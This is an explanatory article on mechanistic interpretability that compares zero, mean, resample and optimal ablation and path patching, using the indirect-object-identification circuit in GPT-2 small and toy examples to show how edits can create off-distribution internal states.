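# Ablation, off-distribution states and the faithfulness of circuit explanations

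## Language models, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its basic experiment is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of one part with a value meant to remove that part's contribution, runs the network again and compares the results. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the method to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain area from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. A weakness of both methods is that damage to one part can alter how the other parts work. An ablated network can also end up in an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers disagree about how much ablation reveals about the unedited network.

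### The forward pass of a transformer

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the forward pass as a series of additions to a vector for each token.

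The chain starts with the embedding, a vector that the network has learned for each token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer changes it in two steps:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that it does no processing of its own and, at any depth, equals the initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A component here is any part whose output a researcher can edit separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

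Attention heads move information between positions in the text. To update one position, a head computes a query vector from the stream at that position, and a key vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output at position i is then

head output = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O

where a_ij is the weight on position j, x_j is the stream there, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean that the weight on that token is large. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the two matrices settle what the head copies. An edit earlier in the network can disturb either one.

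A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the layer adds up these vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

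Before each of these steps, and once more at the very end, the network normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(z) = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Many newer models skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. In both versions the divisor σ depends on the whole vector, so the components are never fully independent. If an ablation shrinks σ at the end of the network by a fifth, every remaining contribution to the output grows by a quarter, even though no other component has changed what it adds.

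In the last step, the unembedding, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix W_U with one column per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score, or logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit also splits into one term per component if σ stays fixed.

### Logit difference, direct effect and total effect

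In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary" and the plausible wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the difference between their log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. A logit difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

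Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured that figure in *Interpretability in the Wild* as an average over 100,000 prompts of this kind. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can be high even when the model gives much of the probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task.

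An intervention overwrites a component's output during the forward pass. The new value may be zero, an average, the component's output on another input, or a value found by optimisation. With the output on another input, researchers usually speak of activation patching. What happens next depends on whether the later components may respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two quantities for a component Z with normal value z and replacement z′, where Y is the output score:

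total effect = Y(Z set to z′, everything later recomputed) − Y(intact)

direct effect = Y(Z set to z′, everything else held at its intact value) − Y(intact)

A toy network has three components, A, B and C, that run in that order. Each adds to the logit difference, and the normalisation scale is fixed. On one prompt, A adds 2. B reads A's output and adds half of it, which is 1. C adds 0.5 whatever the others do.

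| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A set to 0, B and C held | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A set to 0, B and C recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, if C adds 2.5 minus A's output | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ablating A has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −3; the extra −1 comes through B. In the last row, C follows a different rule that also gives 0.5 when A adds 2, so the two versions of the network can't be told apart on this prompt without an intervention. A's direct effect is −2 in both versions, but its total effect changes from −3 to −1 under the new rule.

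If the replacement value is zero, the direct effect is equal in size to the component's own term in the sum of logits, so a researcher can read it from a run without ablation. Only components at the last position can directly affect the next token, because information computed at earlier positions must pass through at least one attention head to reach the last position. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect rather than the direct effect alone.

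Path patching falls between the two. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the influence of one attention head on a chosen receiver, either a later head or the final output. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with unrelated names. In a third run, on the original prompt, they gave the head its value from the second prompt, froze all other heads at their original values, and recorded what arrived at the receiver. In a fourth run, they patched in only that recorded value and let everything after the receiver respond. They let the MLP layers recompute in the third run, so their "direct" influence includes influence that passes through MLPs and is broader than the definition above.

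### The circuit for indirect object identification

A network is also a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular behaviour. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the most studied circuit in any language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Its task is indirect object identification (IOI), as in the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names.

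Five token positions matter for this task. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, "John". S1+1 is the token just after S1, here "went", and END is the final "to", where the model has to predict the name. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure.

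The IOI circuit detects the repeated name at S2, the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from S2 to S1, the first "John", and write a signal into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply similar information indirectly. On text of the form A B … A, an induction head normally attends from the second A to the B that followed the first A, and raises the score of B as the next token. It relies on previous-token heads, which have already copied information about A to the position of B. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output is used to point to S1 rather than to predict that "went" comes next.

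S-inhibition heads carry the result to END. They attend to S2 and write into the stream from which the name mover heads compute their queries, which lowers the name movers' attention to "John". The signal carries information about both which name and which position to avoid, and the position has the stronger influence. The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to into the output. Negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads contribute little in the intact network but take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing.

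In the usual notation, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
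| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | names, in varying proportions |

The evidence for these roles is good for the name movers but weaker for the duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues passed name vectors from early in the network directly through each name mover's W_V and W_O matrices and then through the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, they checked attention patterns on random text but did not examine the matrices. They also left the MLP layers running normally in their circuit experiments, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

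### From ablation to function

Researchers who assign a role to a component on the strength of an ablation reason roughly as follows.

1. The intact network shows some behaviour, with a certain score.
2. A researcher removes one component's contribution and runs the network again.
3. The score falls.
4. The rest of the network goes on working as it did before, so the fall measures what the missing component contributed. *(This is the assumption in dispute.)*
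5. Therefore the component does that job in the intact network, and the size of the fall shows how much it matters.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, summarize ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the task needs the head. Researchers also take an unchanged score as evidence that the component is not needed.

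Step 2 can go wrong because an edit may remove less or more than its target. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied the removal of single directions from a layer's activations. Each direction was chosen using a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations. After the deletion, Jiang trained a fresh probe, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The information was still there, so neither a large drop in task performance nor a negligible one could show whether the model needed it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes the opposite error in networks that label sequences. Where the normalisation pools statistics along the whole sequence, deleting a component also deletes a path that other components share, so ablation attributes both losses to that component. In those networks, ablation and retraining without the component gave results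 that differed by about a factor of ten. Layer normalisation in a transformer does not create such a path, because it treats each position separately.

Farah (2010), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, an article first printed in 1994, named step 4 the "locality" assumption and criticized it. Neuropsychologists who reason from a patient's deficits, Farah wrote, generally suppose that the undamaged parts of the mind work as they did before. The assumption is also doubtful in a transformer, because all later components read from the stream that the ablation has altered. Miller and colleagues warn that replacing a component's whole output affects many pathways at once and may have unintended side effects. In the table of three components above, step 4 holds for C under its first rule but fails under its second, which reduces A's apparent importance by two thirds. *A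 Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) raises the same problem for real models. If later layers compensate, the importance score comes from a network that has already partly repaired the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists circuit discovery, attribution and tests of unlearning (whether a model has really lost some piece of knowledge) among the methods that infer a component's contribution from such scores.

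The negative form of the argument can fail even where step 4 is true. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* constructs cases in which two or more components carry the same decision, and patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating it does not. For example, a network might answer "Mary" whenever the sum of two components is positive, with each component contributing 1 on one prompt and −3 on another. On the first prompt, setting either component to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays the same. Patching in either component's value from the other prompt gives −2, so the answer changes. Neither component compensates for the loss of the other, but a researcher who only set components to zero, one at a time, would conclude that neither matters.

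## What replaces a removed activation: zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

Zeroing a component and patching it can lead to opposite conclusions, as in the last example, because they remove different things. The choice of replacement matters in real models too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compared six replacements on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For a typical component, the most damaging replacement did about nine times as much damage as the least damaging.

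### Definitions

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when we set the component's output to a and recompute everything after it. Each kind of ablation is a rule for choosing a. D is a reference set of inputs, E is an average over D, and L measures how far the edited model's predictions M(x, a) are from the intact model's predictions M(x).

| Replacement | Value of a | What it removes | What it keeps |
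|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole contribution | nothing |
| Mean | E[A(x′)], x′ from D | what varies over D | what is constant over D |
| Resample | A(x′), with x′ drawn from D independently of x | the link to the present input | what is constant over D, plus the details of x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π alters chosen words of x | what those words convey | most other information about x |
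| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, with ε random | precision | a blurred copy of the original |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))] | all information about the present input | whichever constant does the least damage |

Zero ablation also removes any part of the output that is the same on every input. Wang and colleagues note that later components might use this constant part as an implicit bias term. They found zero ablation noisy in practice and used means instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zeroing can even break a model if the component normally writes a very large constant.

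*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the mean over the reference set and δ(x) is the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only δ(x), so the two should agree when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on many grammatical phenomena. For each one, it measures the accuracy lost when the most relevant 1% of units are set to zero and when they are set to a mean. The two losses had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were around a ten-thousandth or less. In GPT-2, where the means often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Results from GPT-2, including those on the IOI circuit, are therefore more likely to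 depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation than results from many newer models.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise are partial, because their replacement values still depend on the input.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a few key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", rather than to a component deep in the network. They then restore the original value of one component at a time to see which brings back the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Even noise this strong seems to leave some information in place. In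 Li and Janson's test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% under noise, and to 8.7% when a single constant replaced the subject's embeddings.

Noise can also mislead researchers about where a computation happens. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping key words for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak in MLP layer importance was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On the IOI task, noise made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although this duplicate-token head helps on ordinary prompts. With noise, the head largely lost its usual attention from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, which keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary one.

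### A component that outputs 4 or 6

Suppose component A outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. A later unit, B, computes |A − 5|, so it outputs 1 on every natural input.

| Replacement for A | Value that B receives | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 3 | scattered around 4 or 6 | about 2.5 on average |
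| Optimal, to keep B's output unchanged | 4 or 6, fixed in advance | 1 |

The mean of A is 5, a value that A never takes, so mean ablation gives B an input it never normally receives. B then outputs |E[A] − 5| = 0, although its average output without ablation is E[|A − 5|] = 1. Running the rest of the network on the average activation can give a different result from running it on each activation and averaging the outputs. The two results would agree if B were linear. If B computed A − 5, for instance, mean ablation would give 0, and resampling would give −1 or 1, with an average of 0.

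B gives 1 as long as A is one unit away from 5, regardless of which value A has taken. A researcher who relied on mean ablation might wrongly conclude that B's output depends on which value that is. Resampling keeps A one unit away from 5, so a researcher who used it would see no effect and could miss B's dependence on A altogether. Zero ablation shows that B depends on A, but the size of the effect mostly reflects how far 5 happens to be from zero.

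### The reference set

Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant over D, the set of inputs that supplies the replacement values. A claim that a head does not matter for a task is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies D.

Wang and colleagues took their means over prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so means over IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which is much of what the circuit has to compute. They also averaged separately for each template, so that activations at verbs would not be mixed with activations at nouns. The resulting means keep information about the sentence's grammar and about the need for a name to come next. Any circuit found with them is therefore a circuit for choosing the name, given that the model is about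 to output one.

Choosing a single source prompt gives finer control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where it processes the language. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries would miss any component that only represents that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

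Resample ablation uses the same operation as activation patching, but for a different purpose. Ablation is meant to remove a component's information, while patching swaps one known piece of information for another so that the researcher can follow the change to the output. Patching also works in two directions. Noising copies activations from an altered prompt into the original run, to test whether the original activations were necessary. Denoising copies activations from the original prompt into the altered run, to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different answers. If an output requires two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either component is enough, noising only one leaves the output intact, and denoising either one restores it.

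Mean ablation and resampling both run into problems when prompts differ in length or structure. Li and Janson noticed that only the longest prompt in the IOI data reaches the last token position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. They pooled the late positions to avoid this. Resampling from a prompt with a different structure replaces the activation for one word with the activation for a very different word. Li and Janson blame this for the high losses they saw under resampling on IOI, whose prompts come from many templates. Losses were low on the greater-than task, where every prompt follows the same template and the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year.

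The choice of replacement can also create an apparent finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, under resample ablation, circuits extracted from one band of inputs had a small but statistically significant advantage on that band in every model tested. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The paper attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation of the circuits.

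In a 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, zeroing an attention head and setting it to its mean had opposite effects. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands of learned directions. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. On 2,000 sequences with such a repeat, zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's strength by 57%, but setting the head to its mean over the same sequences raised it by 7%. The experimenter then dropped a draft circuit explanation in which this one head drives the feature. On this view, the 57% drop came from forcing the head to a value it never takes in training.

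Another possible reading is that mean ablation did not fully remove head 3's signal that a sequence contains a repeat. All 2,000 sequences contain one, so if the head marks repeats in much the same way each time, part of that mark stays in the mean, as it would in an average over IOI prompts. A mean over sequences without repeats would help to tell the two readings apart, but the experimenter did not run that comparison or try resampling. The result also comes from one layer of one model.

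### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could do on a task without a given component. They argue that replacing the component's activation can hurt performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs, and only this effect measures the component's importance. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or creates a conflict between components that never arose in training.

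Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which one component carries all the information about which input the model received. On the first input, the intact model outputs the probabilities (1, 0). If the component carried no information, a sensible model would output (0.5, 0.5), and the loss, defined as the KL divergence between the intact and edited predictions, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the second input, the model outputs (0, 1) and the loss is infinite.

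Optimal ablation keeps spoofing low by replacing the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They also prove that no total ablation can give a lower expected loss. Any total ablation draws a constant independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of those constants, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. Any loss above this minimum under another total method must therefore come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either.

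They used each method to ablate all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced only the names in each prompt, using other names chosen at random.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
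| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the optimal loss, resampling nearly six times and mean ablation three times. The rankings of components by importance also differ between methods. Zero ablation has a rank correlation of only 0.590 with counterfactual ablation, so a researcher who picked the top few heads from each ranking could easily start with different circuits. Optimal ablation has a correlation of 0.907, which Li and Janson count in its favour because they regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the older methods where suitable prompts exist. This is modest support, because it only shows agreement with another ablation method. The average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss, a larger difference than the median suggests, so a minority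 of components must account for most of the gap. Heads that carry names are likely candidates, because a counterfactual prompt makes them supply wrong names.

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without a component, so the intact model may still use a component whose optimal loss is low. Li and Janson concede that the best constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task before. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has spare mechanisms for IOI, the backup name movers, and a constant chosen to minimise the loss may well activate them.

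The constant also depends on how damage is defined. Li and Janson measure damage against the intact model's outputs, including its mistakes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, trains its constants to predict the correct answers. Such a constant can score well by making the circuit more accurate than the model, which doesn't help explain the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead fitted all the constants for a circuit together to imitate the full model, but still found large gaps on IOI between the circuits' answers and the model's.

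### Arguments for means, resampling and zeros

*Causal scrubbing*, an appendix to a method that tests explanations by resampling activations, makes three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that the mean may be far from any value the component actually takes, as with the 5 in the worked example. Another is that the effect on performance can be accidental. Suppose a model predicts numbers, and fixing an irrelevant module at its mean pushes the predictions up. The module will seem useful on data where the model already guesses too high, because ablating it makes the errors worse, and harmful on data where the model guesses too low.

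The remaining objection concerns variation that the model relies on. In the appendix's example, a model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, normally uses modules M1 and M2, and uses M3 only if M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so performance barely falls and M2 looks irrelevant. Under resampling, M2 appears to be on but supplies the wrong information, so the model does significantly worse.

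A reader of Miller and colleagues' work asked whether there is any reason to use mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Let x be the activations under study, y the activations to be replaced, and f the rest of the computation. The reader takes the target to be the average behaviour over all replacements, E[f(x, y)]. One resampled run gives f(x, y) for a single y, which is a noisy estimate of the target but right on average. Mean ablation gives f(x, E[y]), which avoids this noise but can be wrong however large the reference set is, as when B gives 0 instead of 1.

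Miller and colleagues replied that mean ablation and resampling take the same compute per run, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. They had seen this with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on the task of naming which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When the relevant information was removed, accuracy was 33% (chance) with mean ablation and 0% with resampling, because resampling pushed the model towards a specific other sport.

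Part of this disagreement disappears with more draws. If the replacement athletes came at random from all three sports in equal numbers, about a third of them would play the right sport, and average accuracy would return to chance. With loss instead of accuracy, it still matters whether we average the losses or the predictions. In the two-label classifier, a randomly resampled value gives the right label half the time, with a loss of 0, and the wrong label half the time, with an infinite loss. The average loss is infinite, but the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has a loss of 0.69.

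Mean ablation is therefore a poor substitute for resampling wherever later components respond nonlinearly. It is still useful for studying how the model performs when information is missing rather than false. The IOI results support this use, since mean ablation came closer to the optimal loss than resampling did. An optimal constant serves the same purpose better but requires a separate optimisation for each component or circuit.

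The argument for zero ablation is that it addresses the broader question of how the network produces a behaviour from scratch. If researchers zero everything outside an IOI circuit, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If they instead replace those activations with means over similar prompts, the circuit can leave that part out because the means supply it. Miller and colleagues sum this up as "The ablation determines the task." *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes the general point that if some part of the network outputs the same nonzero value throughout a task, zeroing it is likely to ruin the score, while resampling it will barely change the score.

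*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because it investigates whether performance on whole benchmarks, rather than on one narrow kind of prompt, depends on a group of heads. The practical versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It sensibly treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Li and Janson note that zero would be a neutral value in a model trained with dropout, but such training also changes the model and encourages redundancy. A mean over ordinary web text may be a safer way to pose the from-scratch question, because it removes most of the task-specific information and keeps the constant part that later components may rely on.

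### Editing one path

Each of these replacements can apply to a component's whole output or to only one of the connections that carry it. Suppose the small network above outputs Y = A + B, so A contributes both directly and through B. On an input where A is 4, Y is 5.

| Edit | Direct contribution of A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A set to 0 everywhere | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A set to 0 only on the path to the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
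| A set to 0 only on the path to B | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Zeroing the whole component has no net effect, because the loss of 4 on the direct path and the gain of 4 through B cancel out. Path patching can measure the two effects separately.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from pairs of heads to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their result to the stream, the output is

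f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

In a normal run, all four copies of the input are the same. To test the claim that f1 makes no use of f0's output, a researcher replaces only x3 with another input. If the claim is true, the output stays the same. The choice of path does not determine the replacement, which may be a random input, an altered version of the original, a mean or a zero.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The account holds that an induction head directly reads the current token and the token to be copied, and gets the rest of its input from one previous-token head. They fed random text into every other path to the induction heads. On a scale where 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the heads and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example,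 the account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they also allowed paths through which other first-layer heads pass on information about those same tokens. Ablating the entire induction heads would have shown that they matter, but not how much the account of their inputs left out.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses the same approach on sentences about a war that lasted from one year to another. To measure the direct effect of MLP 10, it replaces the layer's value with the value from a prompt whose first year ends in 01, but only on the path to the output.

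Some variants of path patching let other components recompute instead of holding them fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes one head, recomputes everything between it and a later head, then patches only the later head's altered activation into a clean run. The score includes influence that passes through the components in between, so a high score does not establish that the two heads communicate directly.

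## What it means for an internal state to be off distribution

An internal state is off distribution if the network's ordinary inputs never or almost never produce it. One way an edit can create such a state is by giving a component an unusual value, as zero and mean ablation both did to the component that outputs 4 or 6. Some experiments use much more extreme values. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites patching work that multiplies feature values by up to 15.

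An edit may also create an unusual combination, in which each value is normal but the values never occur together. Or it may create a mismatched state, which is a vector that the network produces on some input but that does not fit the current input.

### Unusual combinations and mismatched states

Suppose two components, a and b, output (1, 1) on half of all inputs and (−1, −1) on the other half. A later unit computes max(0, a − b − 1).

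| Edit | (a, b) | a − b − 1 | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| a = 1 patched into (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| a = −1 patched into (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| a set to its mean | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | −2 or 0 | 0 |
| a and b patched from the same input | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The unit outputs 0 on every natural input, but it outputs 1 when a patch produces (1, −1). Resampling a alone produces this pair a quarter of the time, so resampling does not guarantee a natural state, even though every replacement value comes from a real input. Mean ablation happens to keep the unit at 0 here, whereas in the example with 4 and 6, resampling left the later unit undisturbed.

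Patching a and b together avoids the problem for this unit, but the pair may be inconsistent with other activations. Suppose a researcher copies the whole residual stream at one token position from another prompt. The copied vector occurs naturally on that prompt, but later attention heads also read the other positions, which still hold information about the original prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result about steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream at every position to change a model's behaviour. Even if the vector makes the stream at one position equal to its value on another prompt, the two runs almost surely differ at the next position.

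If the researcher copied the stream at every position, the rest of the run would repeat the run on the other prompt. There would be no mismatch, but the researcher could not tell which position matters. A mismatched state is a kind of unusual combination, spread over more of the network. It needs its own name because checking the edited vector alone will not detect it.

### Why patching leaves the natural states

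Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates must produce unusual combinations for most shapes that the set of natural states could have. Their simplest case is a disc of radius r around a centre c. One natural state is c + (r, 0), at the right edge, and another is c + (0, r), at the top. If a patch takes the first coordinate from the state on the right and the second from the state at the top, the result is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

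√(r² + r²) = r√2

which puts it outside the disc. Many other patches stay inside. If natural states fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks both states at random, only about 9.5% of patches leave it. But if natural states lie only on the rim, almost every patch does. Layer normalisation creates a similar situation in real models. Before the learned scale and shift, it gives every vector of d entries a length of √d, so copying a few entries between two normalised vectors will almost always produce a vector of the wrong length.

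In general, all such patches stay within a set of states only if the set is a Cartesian product, meaning that every value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. To see why, choose a value for each coordinate, each taken from some state in the set. Start with the state that supplies the first value, patch in the second value from the state that supplies it, and continue through the remaining coordinates. If no patch leaves the set, the final state belongs to it, and that state has all the chosen values. The set {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} is not a product because it lacks (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The only convex sets that are products are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

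The same proof works if each "coordinate" is a whole vector, such as one attention head's output. Heads in a transformer read from a shared stream, so their outputs are unlikely to vary independently. The theorem guarantees that some patch will produce a state outside the natural ones, but not that this state will be far from them or that it will affect later layers.

### Measured distances

To see how far edits go in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models.

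- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model, in 100 contexts at four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with the originals.
- Distributed alignment search learns which subspace of the activations holds a hypothesised variable, and swaps the contents of that subspace between inputs. They took 1,000 edited vectors from an earlier experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

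They measured the Euclidean distance between each edited vector and the natural vector it should approximate. They also estimated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to match the other. As a baseline, they compared natural vectors with one another. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. Other measures included each edited vector's distance to the nearest natural vector, its distance to a flat approximation of the natural vectors nearby, and the estimated density of natural vectors at its location.

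Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the three methods are invalid. Mean-difference patching often changes behaviour in the intended way despite the divergence. A distance measure also weights every direction equally, even though a large change in one direction may have no effect on later layers while a small change in another has a strong effect.

Turning a distance into a yes-or-no test is also harder than it looks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to each component's activations on a set of inputs. It flags a patched activation a if

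D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)) > 2

When the activation is a single number, the default threshold flags about 5% of Gaussian data. But D grows with the number of entries. For a vector of 64 entries it is typically about 8, so the same threshold would flag nearly every natural activation. A Gaussian can also miss gaps in the data. For the component that outputs 4 or 6, μ is 5, so D is zero at 5, even though the component never outputs that value.

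### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution state matters only if something later in the network responds to it. Let ψ be the later computation and X a set of natural states. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of all vectors v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

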